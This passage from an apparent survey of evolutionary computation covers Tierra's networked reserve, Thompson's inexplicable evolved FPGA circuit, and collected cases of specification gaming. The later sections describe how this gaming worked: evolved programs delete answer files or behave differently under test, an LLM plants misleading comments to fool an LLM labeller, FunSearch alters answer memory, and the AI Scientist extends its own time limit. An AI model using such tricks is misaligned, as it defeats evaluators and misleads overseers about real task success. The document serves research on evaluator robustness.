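Weak tests could produce a figure like that by missing the damage, so the researchers altered only code that the tests ran. They also included four sorting programs with tests that covered every instruction, and between 21% and 30% of the altered versions still passed. They checked 35 passing versions of one sorting program by hand and found them all correct. Some did redundant work, and others printed different spacing.

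Harmless changes can also accumulate. Starting from another sorting program, Schulte and colleagues kept only altered versions that passed the tests, altered those again, and repeated this until the survivors were 250 changes away from the original. The survivors became more tolerant of further changes. They also grew longer, resembling the bloat described in the previous section, but tolerance increased even when the researchers prevented growth.

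Langdon and Petke (2017) reached a similar result for source code in *Software is Not Fragile*. They tried all the simple changes to executed code in C, C++ and CUDA, a language for graphics processors. Up to 89% of the versions that compiled ran without error, and a few were improvements. A program can run without error and still give a wrong answer. But the field of genetic improvement now uses evolutionary search to repair existing software and make it faster. Its community website, Genetic Improvement of Software, lists a fifteenth international workshop in April 2026.

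Ray used "brittle" to mean both that working programs are a tiny fraction of all possible programs and that almost any mutation of a working program breaks it. The first claim can be true while the second is false, because many of the programs one mutation away from a working program may also work, and evolution needs only those. The studies of ordinary software contradict the second claim but provide little evidence about the first.

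*Computational Life* (2024) bears on the first, at least for very short programs. Its experiment filled a grid with 16-byte programs of random noise and ran them on an emulated Z80, a commercial processor from the 1970s that was not designed for evolution. Each step joined two neighbouring programs and ran the result for 256 processor steps, during which either half could overwrite the other. Self-copying programs emerged from the noise. The emulator kept programs from reaching memory outside the pair's 32 bytes, so a stray jump could not crash anything. Ray had named this kind of tolerance for errors as the first requirement of an evolvable machine. A real instruction set seems able to do without his other changes if the machine running it provides that tolerance.

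None of these experiments shows a self-copying program evolving on an ordinary computer under an ordinary operating system. The changes to existing software moved whole statements or instructions, whereas Tierra flips single bits, and the altered programs only had to keep working, not reproduce. Ray may still be right that self-copying programs are unlikely to evolve on ordinary computers. But mutations break ordinary code far less often than he assumed, so the argument that Tierra's programs are confined has to rest on Tierra's design.

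### The reserve on the internet

On a single machine, a program of 20 to 60 bytes copies itself so quickly that nothing more elaborate can compete, and Ray acknowledged in *Selecting Naturally for Differentiation* (1998) that Tierra had produced only modest increases in complexity. *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* (Ray, 1995) proposed spreading Tierra over thousands of computers and running it on processor time their owners were not using. The amount of spare time would vary with people's habits, and Ray hoped this would favour programs that could sense where time was plentiful and move there, perhaps travelling around the planet to stay on its night side.

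The programs would have no direct access to the network. A program would execute a Tierra instruction to send a message or move, and the simulation software, which does not evolve, would carry out the transfer. This software would connect only to other copies of Tierra. Ray compared it to a mail program, which carries messages from people whom nobody controls and who are sometimes malicious, without harming the network.

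The comparison is less reassuring than he intended, because the worm of 1988 had spread partly through a flaw in sendmail, a widely used mail program. Software that does not evolve can still have bugs, and mutated programs often trigger them. When the developers first turned on mutation in the network version, in May 1996, it soon crashed with memory faults. Mutated programs had run new instructions that nobody had tested, and the operating system stopped the simulator when it tried to use memory it was not allowed to access.

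Ray also promised hard limits on how much each program could send, and suggested charging programs for network use if traffic became a problem. Sun Microsystems hired Tsutomu Shimomura, a security expert known for tracking down the hacker Kevin Mitnick, to review the project.

The plan to harvest useful programs from the reserve weakened the main safeguard, which was that the programs were only data on real machines. Ray expected people to breed programs for practical work and perhaps translate them into code that would run directly on those machines. He proposed to "neuter" them first, so that they could not copy themselves, and to use them where no mutation occurred. His own experiment suggests that removing mutation would not have been enough, since evolution in Tierra had continued without it, so safety would have depended on the neutering.

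### What the network tests found

In the network tests, each program could query other machines to find out how fast and how crowded they were. In early tests, mutations damaged the code that checked whether an earlier answer was still recent enough, so programs sent queries more and more often, and this traffic grew a hundredfold or a thousandfold. The developers then made each query take ten processor steps instead of one, which reduced the problem but did not end it.

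By early 1997 the network covered about 140 machines in Japan, the United States, England, Belgium and Switzerland. On 14 February someone complained that Tierra was flooding the network, and the team went back to testing within one institute. They later removed the request instruction. But in a full-scale test that August, ordinary movement between sites still produced too much traffic, up to half of the total in and out of some well-connected sites. The team then planned to route all traffic between sites through servers that would measure and limit it.

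The programs could cause all of this without leaving the simulated machine. The design controlled which machines they could reach but did not adequately control how much of the network they used. Ray had foreseen the problem in 1995, but in 1997 his team was still looking for limits that worked.

The biological results were mixed. The new ancestor had one group of processors for copying and another for sensing the network. For more than a year, selection kept eliminating the sensing part, and programs that moved at random did better. One reason was a bug that showed every program only about the first fifteen machines on the network list. After the team fixed it in November 1997, both parts survived long periods of evolution on a network of 60 machines. Ray (1998) reported that some genes had been duplicated and that the copies gradually diverged in structure and function between the two parts.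 The number of parts did not increase.

In *Living Together*, Ray warned that the interests of evolving programs "may conflict with our own" even when the programs are confined. Selection keeps whatever copies itself, whether or not it suits the people running the computer. Ray therefore wanted to restrict the peripheral devices available to the programs, since a program that stays inside its simulated machine can still do harm through any equipment connected to that machine.

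## Thompson's evolved circuit: designs that work and resist explanation

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, ran an evolutionary search on a real chip. Candidate designs could use any physical property of the silicon, whereas Tierra's programs could use only what Ray had built into the simulated machine. The search found a circuit that did its job almost perfectly, but Thompson could not explain how it worked.

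### A chip that tells two tones apart

The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small logic cells whose functions and wiring a computer can change by loading a string of bits. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a 10 × 10 corner of a 64 × 64 grid. Each cell could exchange signals with its four neighbours and compute a simple logical function of the signals it received. Eighteen bits set up each cell, so a candidate circuit was a string of 1,800 bits.

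The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the waves with a clock or filter them with a resistor and a capacitor, but Thompson provided neither. Each cell responds in under five nanoseconds, while one wave lasts 100,000 nanoseconds at 10 kHz and a million at 1 kHz. The cells therefore had to measure intervals far longer than their response times, which many people thought would be impossible.

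The search began with 50 random strings. In each generation it copied the best one unchanged and bred the other 49 by crossover and mutation, with an average of 2.7 mutated bits per string. To score a circuit, a computer loaded it onto the chip and played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. An electronic integrator added up the output voltage over each burst, and the score was

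```
fitness = 1/10 × | k₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings) |
```

Because the formula takes the absolute value, either tone could produce the high output. Thompson chose the nearly equal constants k₁ and k₂ so that a circuit that passed its input straight to its output would score zero. Without this correction, small measurement effects gave such circuits a positive score, and the search could not get past them. Earlier experiments had also failed when the score depended only on whether the output was above or below the threshold between a logical 0 and 1, which gave no credit for small improvements.

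The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations the best one more or less copied its input, and by generation 650 it responded differently to the two tones. Around generation 2,550 the best circuit's output had waveforms that Thompson thought would look absurd to a digital designer. By generation 3,500 the behaviour looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared at about generation 4,100. Thompson stopped the run at generation 5,000. The run took two to three weeks, nearly all of it spent testing circuits one at a time with the tones, for five seconds each.

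### Cells with no connection to the output

Thompson then looked for the parts of the circuit that affected its performance. He traced every path that led to the output, which ruled out about half of the cells and wires. In a stricter test, he repeatedly chose a cell at random, held its output at 0 or 1, measured the fitness again, and left the output held if the circuit did no worse. Some cells had so little influence that he had to watch the oscilloscope for several minutes to notice it. That left 32 cells whose outputs he could not hold constant without making the circuit perform worse.

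Some of these 32 cells had no path to the output. Most had a small effect, and fixing one added stray pulses or a short delay. But fixing one cell severely damaged the circuit, even though that cell's own output went nowhere. Two working connections were routed across it. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling.

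The circuit also depended on the conditions it evolved in. The chip had stayed within 5 degrees of 31.2°C during the run. Its output for one of the tones became unsteady at 43.0°C, next to a 60-watt light bulb, and at 23.5°C, with the laboratory windows open. When Thompson loaded the final population onto another part of the same chip, the best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and just 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

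### What the later analysis explained

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later drew the circuit as an ordinary logic diagram and saw that a high input voltage breaks all the feedback loops in the main part of the circuit. Within 20 nanoseconds, every gate there settles into a fixed state. Power consumption drops to its resting level, and they found no pulses when they used a detector built to catch very short ones. The output changes only after the input voltage falls again, and does so within 200 nanoseconds. So the circuit responds to how long the input was high (half a millisecond for the lower tone and a twentieth of a millisecond for the higher one), although nothing in it was switching during that time.

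When the input falls, the loops start to oscillate, and the first 100 nanoseconds depend on how long the input was high. The rest of the circuit turns the difference into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell understood this part well enough to reproduce it in simulation. They could also explain the unconnected cells, which all lay on or next to the path of timing-critical signals. In the simulation, changing the delays on that path had much the same effect as interfering with those cells on the chip.

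They never established what stores the length of the pulse. A simulation of the whole circuit did not work, and neither did a copy built from separate chips. They ruled out hidden switching activity and the chip's own heating. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell mention one possibility, parasitic capacitance, which is the small, unintended capacity of wires and transistors to hold electric charge.

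This explanation of how the circuit worked was incomplete, but it gave a reason to trust the circuit over long periods. Each test during evolution lasted only five seconds, so the search could not have detected a circuit that would work for hours and then fail. But the high half of every input wave returns the gates to the same fixed state, so errors are very unlikely to build up over time.

### Testing on several chips

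An evaluator that tests circuits on a single chip doesn't penalize them for relying on that chip's peculiarities. Thompson therefore continued evolving the final population on five chips held at the limits of the conditions he wanted the circuit to tolerate, including temperature, power supply and differences in manufacture. Gordon and Bentley report in *On Evolvable Hardware* that the circuits became fairly robust in four out of five cases.

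In a later experiment, Thompson and Layzell ran every candidate circuit on four chips and used the lowest of the four scores as its fitness, so a trick that worked on only one chip did not raise its fitness. Their search kept a single circuit, made three random changes at a time, and undid them if the score fell. Each cell could use a clock or ignore it. *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design*, a set of lecture slides about the experiment (Silva and Floriano, 2009), describes the result as a circuit that worked almost perfectly and withstood changes in temperature. Testing on several chips had made the design more dependable, but nobody could explain exactly why it worked.

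Varied tests do not always produce a circuit that works in untested conditions. Gordon and Bentley contrast Thompson's success with Miller and Thomson's attempt to evolve a circuit that multiplies three-bit numbers. Miller and Thomson's search tested candidates on a sample of the possible inputs and never found a circuit that was right for all of them, even when it drew a new sample in every generation. One likely reason is that a circuit that works at two temperatures will probably work at those in between, whereas getting one multiplication right is only weak evidence that a circuit will get another right.

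The problem persists on modern chips. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved an oscillator on a cheap current FPGA and loaded it onto three others of the same model. Two produced no output, and the third ran at a completely different frequency. When they heated the original chip to 62°C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output dropped to zero, and normal behaviour returned as the chip cooled. The test covered only one evolved circuit, whose frequency was unstable even on the original chip, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur.

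Researchers produced little more evidence, because work of this kind nearly stopped around 2000. Whitley and colleagues blame the manufacturer for discontinuing Thompson's chip and the industry for keeping the bit formats of later chips secret. Others had blamed slow evaluation and the difficulty of evolving larger circuits.

### The oscillator that was a radio

Layzell also built a board on which a computer could connect components in any combination through electronic switches. Using ten transistors, he tried to evolve a circuit that oscillated at 25 kHz without the capacitors that normally set the timing. Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so a search that rewarded only oscillation had no way to rank the early circuits. Layzell therefore also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise.

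Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some circuits in the other runs scored well without oscillating stably. They were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, with the metal tracks of the circuit board serving as an aerial. The signals happened to be steady enough during the two milliseconds of measurement. The output voltage of many of these circuits also rose when someone held a hand near the board.

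The genuine oscillators were also sensitive to their surroundings. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%, and a simulation that included all the parasitic capacitance Layzell expected did not oscillate. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. After the computer reloaded them, they worked again whether the iron was on or off, as long as the computer set the switches in the same order as before. They seemed to depend on some initial electric charge.

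In one earlier case, Layzell did find the cause. Some of his circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, because current flowed to ground through it. When he represented the oscilloscope as a resistor in a simulation, the simulated circuit worked too. The explanation was simple once he treated the oscilloscope as part of the circuit.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because a programmer has to decide in advance which outside influences a simulated circuit can respond to. Such designs may be hard to explain for the same reason. People usually analyse a circuit with the simplified description they would use to simulate it, and here that description left out something the circuit needed.

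### Three reasons a program is hard to read

An evolved program can be hard to understand because it is large, because much of its code is inactive, or because it works on an unfamiliar principle. Thompson's circuit is hard to understand almost entirely for the third reason, since it has only 32 working cells and he had already identified the inactive ones.

Human designers avoid this difficulty by dividing a system into parts, limiting how the parts can affect each other, and building larger parts from smaller ones. Thompson deliberately imposed none of these limits on his search. In *Explorations in design space*, Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999) hypothesized that engineers using conventional methods never consider most possible circuits, and that evolution can explore some of these. If so, engineers will have little experience with the designs evolution finds.

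Much of what makes ordinary tree programs hard to read is inactive code. Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024), in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, measured how much smaller the trees become without it. They use the biological term phenotype for the part of a tree that determines what the program does. To extract it, they record the output of every branch on all the training data, look for branches with identical outputs, and replace the largest with the smallest. For example, 3 × x can replace x + x + x, even if the two are in different parts of the tree. A branch that always equals 0 because it multiplies by zero can shrink to a single 0.

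The experiments used populations of 100 programs, evolved for 100 generations on five real data sets with no limit on tree depth. Removing redundant code made the average tree two to three times smaller. The reduction would have been far greater in Langdon's long multiplexer runs, where less than 1% of a typical tree affected the output.

A simplified program that matches the original on the training data may still differ from it on new data. In practice the two gave different results in only about 1% of cases, and Banzhaf and Bakurov attribute those differences to rounding. Langdon's multiplexer runs avoided the problem by testing every possible input. The simplified programs, or phenotypes, also grew during the runs, though much more slowly than the full trees.

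To shrink the trees further, Banzhaf and Bakurov also merged branches whose outputs were merely similar. This made the average tree 10 to 20 times smaller but changed what the programs computed. The population's average error fell, but the best programs suffered, and with the coarser approximations they barely improved over the whole run. In one example, the best program shrank to a single node and was of little use. The study's headline reduction of up to 20 times therefore involves some change in behaviour, while the reduction that preserves behaviour is two to three times.

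### Evolved circuits that engineers could recognise

Koza's group also evolved electronic circuits, and engineers could recognise known designs among them. *Genetic Programming is an Automated Invention Machine* lists 21 cases in which genetic programming reproduced patented inventions or groups of them. The inventions range from a filter that George Campbell patented in 1917 to an adjustable filter that Infineon patented in 2001. Koza called such results human-competitive because people had once considered the same inventions worth patenting.

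One of the evolved circuits was a crossover filter, which sends low frequencies to a loudspeaker's woofer and high ones to its tweeter. *Synthesis of a Crossover Filter* reports that the search divided the problem into parts by itself, as an engineer would. This makes the circuit much easier to analyse than one in which every component affects every other.

These designs came from a simulator in which standard components obeyed known equations. A simulated circuit cannot depend on stray radio waves or on neighbouring components it isn't connected to unless the programmer included those effects, so an engineer can in principle trace everything it does. But a search can exploit the simulator's mistakes. Gordon and Bentley report that Koza's group could not build many of its circuits because the simulator allowed unrealistic behaviour such as extremely high currents. The simulator also tested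 every circuit at exactly 27°C.

The list doesn't show how often evolved circuits are readable, because Koza's group selected these examples for their resemblance to existing inventions. An evolved circuit can also reproduce what a patented one does without anyone understanding how it works. Search is most valuable when it finds designs people don't already know, which are also the hardest to recognize. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) mentions algorithms that proposed experiments which researchers at first dismissed as impossible and later found to work.

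Three obstacles to reading a program are inactive code, excessive size and unfamiliar principles. Simplification can remove inactive code, provided the tests cover the inputs that matter. It reduces size safely only when the excess code is inactive. If every part of a large program contributes to its behaviour, making the program smaller changes what it does, as happened with the approximate trees. Simplification does not make an unfamiliar principle clearer, and it can remove part of the mechanism if it relies on an incomplete description. For example, an engineer relying on Thompson's wiring diagram could have deleted cells that the circuit needed.

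Understanding an unfamiliar design requires experiments like Thompson and Layzell's, and even those left the central mechanism unexplained. The alternative is to restrict the search to components and connections that people understand. Bird and Layzell acknowledge that such limits make evolved circuits easier to understand, but the limits also exclude the unconventional designs that were a main reason for using evolution.

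## Programs that scored well without doing the task

Some circuits in Layzell's oscillator experiment earned good scores by amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. These circuits were evaluator exploits, which are programs or other evolved designs that earn a high score without doing the intended task. For decades, researchers shared stories of exploits mostly in conversation.

### Collecting the stories

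Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) wrote *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* to put these stories in print. They sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they called a "greatest hits" collection. The accounts are first-hand, and everyone who submitted a chosen one became a co-author. Many describe exploits, while others describe legitimate solutions that were better than anyone expected, or striking resemblances to biology.

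Lehman and colleagues give three reasons why so few of these results had been published. Many scientists consider surprise too subjective for a paper. The surprises were usually unrelated to the question under study, or got in the way of answering it. Researchers also tend to report only the final, successful experiment, so someone who corrects a faulty fitness function and reruns the search leaves out the first run.

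A collection like this can show that a kind of failure happens, how it came about and what stopped it, but not how often it happens. Nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd occurred. Researchers chose which stories to submit, the organisers kept the best, and exploits that nobody noticed could not be submitted.

Lehman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that surprises are common. The variety of the stories is good evidence that no single system or method causes them. But a field that has run experiments for decades could produce 90 stories even if exploits were rare, so the number of stories is much weaker evidence that surprises are common. Surveying researchers about how often their systems surprise them, as Lehman and colleagues suggest, would be a first step.

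### Programs that copied more slowly under test

Avida, like Tierra, is a world of self-copying programs, but its programs can earn extra processor speed by performing certain computations. Charles Ofria wanted to study how Avida populations adapt to high mutation rates, particularly how their programs become harder for mutations to damage. Faster copying would have obscured this effect, so he tried to eliminate every mutation that sped up copying. After each mutation, the system paused, ran the mutant alone in a test environment, and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent.

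Ofria wanted to prevent faster copying in the main population, so he removed mutants that copied faster in a test environment. Copying speed stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some mutants stopped copying when they received those inputs but copied quickly otherwise. They passed the test and then outbred their relatives. No program had to understand that it was in a test, because the filter itself selected for mutants that copied quickly only outside it.

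Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but speeds kept rising, because a program that only sometimes performed the computations that earned it speed had a fair chance of passing. Ofria finally fixed the problem by tracking copying speed in the main population itself and removing any program that would have copied faster than its ancestors. Programs then no longer ran in a separate test where they could behave differently.

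### Creatures that gained energy from errors

In the early 1990s Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, along with the simple neural networks that moved their joints. Sims wanted them to walk, and measured their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, and some added a somersault. Falling did move them quickly, but only once, so Sims gave each creature time to fall before he started measuring.

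Peter Krcah later tried to breed creatures that jumped, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most of the results were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but some were tall towers that stood still. Krcah therefore changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started lowest, which ruled out standing still. The search then produced a creature with a heavy "head" on a long thin pole. Instead of jumping, it toppled head first and somersaulted, swinging its foot high into the air and scoring nearly ten times better than before.

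In these cases the simulated physics was accurate and the score was at fault. In Sims's swimming experiments the physics itself was wrong. The simulator used Euler's method, which moves everything forward in short time steps and assumes that speeds and forces stay constant during each one. The resulting errors can add energy. For a weight oscillating on a spring, the basic form of the method gives

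```
energy after a step = energy before × (1 + (ω × h)²)
```

where h is the length of the step and ω is proportional to how fast the weight oscillates. If ω × h is 0.01, the energy grows by about 1% over 100 steps. If the weight oscillates ten times faster, it grows to 2.7 times its original value. Sims's creatures were more complicated than a weight on a spring, but fast motion caused trouble for them too. Some evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the errors drove them through the water at impossible speeds. Others jumped by knocking two of their own corners together, which triggered a fault in the collision code. Sims fixed both problems, and the creatures went on to evolve realistic ways of moving.

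Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem when evolving soft robots to move across the ground. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Bodies of only a few cells evolved, and their lowest cells could sink into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed them out with a strong upward force, and the robots vibrated across the ground. The team raised the minimum body size, damped contact with the ground and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

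Robert Feldt came across an arithmetic error in 1997 while evolving software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The evaluator rewarded gentle forces, and Feldt became suspicious when nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. These programs applied forces so large that the value overflowed and the simulator recorded a force of zero. The experiment later contributed to the use of evolutionary search to find software bugs.

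Sims (1994) warned early on that simulation bugs "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". Sims also offers a video of the outtakes, labelled "bloopers", in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*.

### Repairs that satisfied the tests

GenProg uses genetic programming to repair faulty software. GenProg's *Evolutionary Program Repair* page describes each candidate as a list of edits to the original source code, with higher fitness for candidates that pass more tests. The user wants a correct program, but the search can measure only test results.

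In one trial, GenProg had to repair a program that sometimes sorted numbers incorrectly. The tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. The tests also needed to check that the output contained the same numbers as the input, a condition a human programmer would have taken for granted.

Another experiment compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One candidate deleted the answer files when it ran, and the test gave a perfect score when it found nothing to compare. A third project limited each program's processor time, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses none. In each case the researchers rewrote the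 fitness function or banned the behaviour, and the search eventually produced working repairs.

Unlike the anecdotes, program repair research also provides a count of how many successes were real. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) describes an experiment with three repair methods on 224 bugs in existing programs. Together the methods produced 84 patches that passed all the tests, covering 47 bugs. In an earlier version of the study, with 59 patches, the researchers checked 42 by hand and found only 8 that were undoubtedly correct.

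The other 34 are not necessarily exploits as blatant as the empty list, and the researchers could not settle every case. Only one of the three methods, a version of GenProg, was evolutionary, so weak tests seem to be a problem for any automatic method that stops when the tests pass.

### How an exploit spreads

Selection can act only on what the evaluator measures. If the evaluator measures speed, falling over scores as well as walking when both produce the same speed. An exploit is also often easier to reach than a real solution. A single edit may be enough to make a broken sorting program return an empty list, while repairing the sort requires a specific edit in a specific place.

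Exploits may still be rare, but a search tries many candidates. Suppose that one new program in 10,000 happens to be an exploit. A run of 500 programs over 50 generations tries 25,000 of them, and if each has the same independent chance, the probability of at least one exploit is

```
1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^25,000 ≈ 92%
```

Selection then copies it. In tournaments of seven, like those in Langdon's multiplexer runs, a program with the highest score in the population wins every tournament it enters, except against others with the same score. If a share x of the population carries the exploit and children always inherit it, the expected share in the next generation is

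```
1 − (1 − x)⁷
```

This turns one program in 500 into about 7 copies after one generation, then 47, 248 and 496. Crossover and mutation would break some of the copies and slow the spread, but a single lucky program can still take over a population within a few generations. The program that deleted the answer files affected the population even faster, because the others got perfect scores before that program had any descendants.

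The same process explains why one fix is often not enough. Closing a loophole removes the programs that used it, but the search continues until it finds another, as happened to Krcah and Ofria. It also happened to William Punch when he and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space, which the physicists' energy model had not ruled out. They corrected the model, but the search then produced a result that broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

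A suspiciously good score can also be genuine. Babak Hodjat's team evolved a multiplexer that seemed to have too few rules to work. They suspected an exploit, so they tested it on every possible input, and it was right every time. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the system evaluated them. The score alone could not show that the program was correct, so the team needed a check that had played no part in the selection. Lehman and colleagues recommend regularly watching what simulated creatures do.

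### Comments that misled a language model

A sequel by Dharna and colleagues extends the collection to machine learning in general. It has 26 accounts, 16 of them new and 10 from public sources such as interviews, papers and blog posts. It repeats the radio circuit and also includes successes such as AlphaGo's unexpected moves in the board game Go. Dharna and colleagues asked contributors for surprising behaviour, especially behaviour that might seem unsafe, so the selection probably favours exploits even more than the first collection did. The sequel mostly leaves out tests staged to see whether a model will misbehave.

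One case involves an LLM on each side of the evaluator. *ACES* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that generates programming puzzles in Python. Each puzzle is a short test program, and a solution is a program whose output passes the test, so a computer can check the pair by running it. Pourcel and colleagues wanted puzzles that required many different combinations of ten skills, such as recursion or string manipulation. Each skill is either needed or not, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and the system's archive has a compartment for each.

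The loop picks a combination of skills at random, shows an LLM the archived puzzles that match it most closely, and asks for a new puzzle requiring those skills. If the new puzzle and its solution run correctly, a second LLM call labels the skills involved, and the label decides which compartment the puzzle goes into. The system therefore measures diversity by labels that could be wrong.

Dharna and colleagues report that in a variant that started with only three puzzles, the generator began to open its code with comments that listed the requested skills. The code underneath was often simple and unrelated to those skills. The labeller repeated the list from the comments, so the archive filled with puzzles that were labelled as more diverse than they were. The researchers fixed this by showing the labeller only the solution's code, without the comments.

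The loop's design could have helped such a trick spread. When the target is a combination of skills, the LLM's prompt may include an example puzzle wrongly filed under those skills, and the new puzzle may then copy its misleading comment. This could happen without any change to the LLM, because selection would act through the examples in the prompt.

Pourcel and colleagues compared the labeller's answers with human labels on 60 puzzles. The labeller was reliable for most skills but sometimes missed ones that a puzzle required. They also noticed that in many generated puzzles, the test program did most of the computing and the solution only supplied a few values. Such a pair passes when run, but the solution doesn't contain the algorithm that a solver was meant to write.

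### Whether foundation models make exploits worse

Foundation models are large models trained on very broad data, and LLMs are the best-known kind. Dharna and colleagues argue that these models "supercharge" exploits, even though one might hope that training on human writing would give them enough common sense to see what a task is for.

Their evidence is six accounts, including ACES, and the other five vary in how well they support the claim. In one, Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus wrote that a sentence planted in a long document looked like a test, but it didn't exploit anything. Two others show that a learned evaluator can be exploited. A language model trained to score highly on a model that rated positive sentiment ended every story with a wedding party. An automated search for prompts that would make an LLM answer unsafely instead collected prompts that led the safety classifier to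 label safe answers as unsafe. The researchers replaced the classifier's score with a judge that compared answers, which was harder to exploit.

The closest case to a comparison between LLM-guided and earlier methods comes from the dungeon game NetHack. Martin Klissarov and colleagues used an LLM's judgments of progress to reward a game-playing agent. The evaluator recorded the agent as reaching a character called the Oracle in 40% of attempts, but the agent had stayed on the first level. It had eaten a monster that causes hallucinations, which made other monsters change appearance at random, and the evaluator counted one that looked like the Oracle. Earlier methods had not found this exploit. The researchers speculated that the LLM's guidance had made the agent explore better.

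Human examples may also steer a search away from an exploit. In an experiment with the game Minecraft, an agent trained first on a broad set of videos of human play used a glitch in the recipe menu to earn rewards for items it had never made. A version trained only on the opening minutes of human games did not use the glitch. The researchers thought this was because it had a stronger habit of making basic tools properly.

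Several of the LLM cases have older counterparts. In FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which an LLM writes programs for mathematical problems, one program altered the memory holding the correct answer, according to Alex Novikov, who worked on the system. GenProg had deleted its answer files years earlier, without an LLM. The AI Scientist, an LLM-based research system, edited its own code to extend a time limit. GenProg's programs had similarly avoided a limit on processor time by sleeping.

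LLMs add one new way to score well without doing the task, because a comment in a program can mislead an evaluator that reads the code instead of only running it. Novikov also thinks that asking an LLM for code and then running it is probably more prone to exploits than evolving more restricted objects, because code can interfere with the system that tests it. This is an experienced researcher's impression, and it is as much about evolving code as about using an LLM. In the calculation above, an LLM could make an exploit more likely than one in 10,000 because it knows common programming tricks, or less likely because it usually attempts the task as described.

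The sequel gives no more information than the first collection about how often exploits occur. To test its claim, someone would have to run the same search against the same evaluator with and without a foundation model, then count the exploits among all the candidates, including those that weren't amusing enough for anyone to report.

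## The deceptive maze and the search for novelty

An evaluator can measure exactly what its designers want and still lead a search away from the best program. This happens in deceptive landscapes, where the intermediate programs that lead to the best one score worse than those the search has already found. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compares the problem to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone pulls their fingers apart. To escape, they must first push their fingers together, which seems to make things worse.

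### A trap in four bits

The simplest deceptive landscapes are trap functions. In one example, each candidate is a string of four bits. The string 1111 scores 4, and every other string scores 3 minus its number of ones.

| Number of ones | Strings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |

The string 0000 scores 3, and flipping any one of its four bits lowers the score to 2. A search that moves to the best neighbour until no neighbour scores higher will end at 0000 from 11 of the 16 possible starting strings. It reaches 1111 only if it starts there or one flip away.

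The other way out of 0000 is to flip all four bits at once. If each bit flips independently with probability p, the chance of this is p⁴. At a mutation rate of 25% per bit, it happens in one child in 256, and at 1%, in one child in 100 million. Drawing strings at random, ignoring the scores, would produce 1111 in one draw out of 16.

Random drawing is impractical for longer strings. Ten of these traps in a row make a string of 40 bits, which has about a trillion possible values. A search stuck at all zeros then has to flip all four bits in one block without disturbing the other 36. Even at the best mutation rate for this, 10%, only about one child in 440,000 solves a given block.

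Crossover doesn't remove the problem, because the wrong pieces have higher average scores. Strings that begin with 0 score 1.5 on average, compared with 1.125 for strings that begin with 1. Strings with zeros in any two or three positions also score higher on average than strings with ones there. David Goldberg's original definition of deception, from 1987, was about this problem, in which good small pieces do not combine into the best whole.

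Lehman and Stanley use a much looser definition. They call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary search does not solve it in a reasonable time. This also covers flat landscapes, where the score gives no direction, and it makes hard problems deceptive almost by definition.

### Robots that end up somewhere new

Lehman and Stanley's remedy was to stop using the goal for selection. In their method, novelty search, the programs that behave most differently from those seen before become parents. They first tested it on a simulated robot in a maze, in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008).

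A small neural network steers the robot. Six sensors measure the distance to the nearest wall in different directions, and four more indicate roughly where the goal lies. The network's outputs turn the robot and push it forward. The robot has 400 time steps to come within five units of the goal. The search starts with very small networks and can add connections and nodes to them.

The ordinary fitness function was 300 minus the robot's straight-line distance from the goal at the end of the run. Both mazes had dead ends close to the goal, so robots that got stuck there scored well. In the harder maze, the search had to produce robots that finished much further from the goal before it could find one that reached it.

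Novelty search used the robot's final position as its behaviour. The score was the average distance to the k most similar behaviours:

```
novelty(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + ... + dist(x, μₖ)]
```

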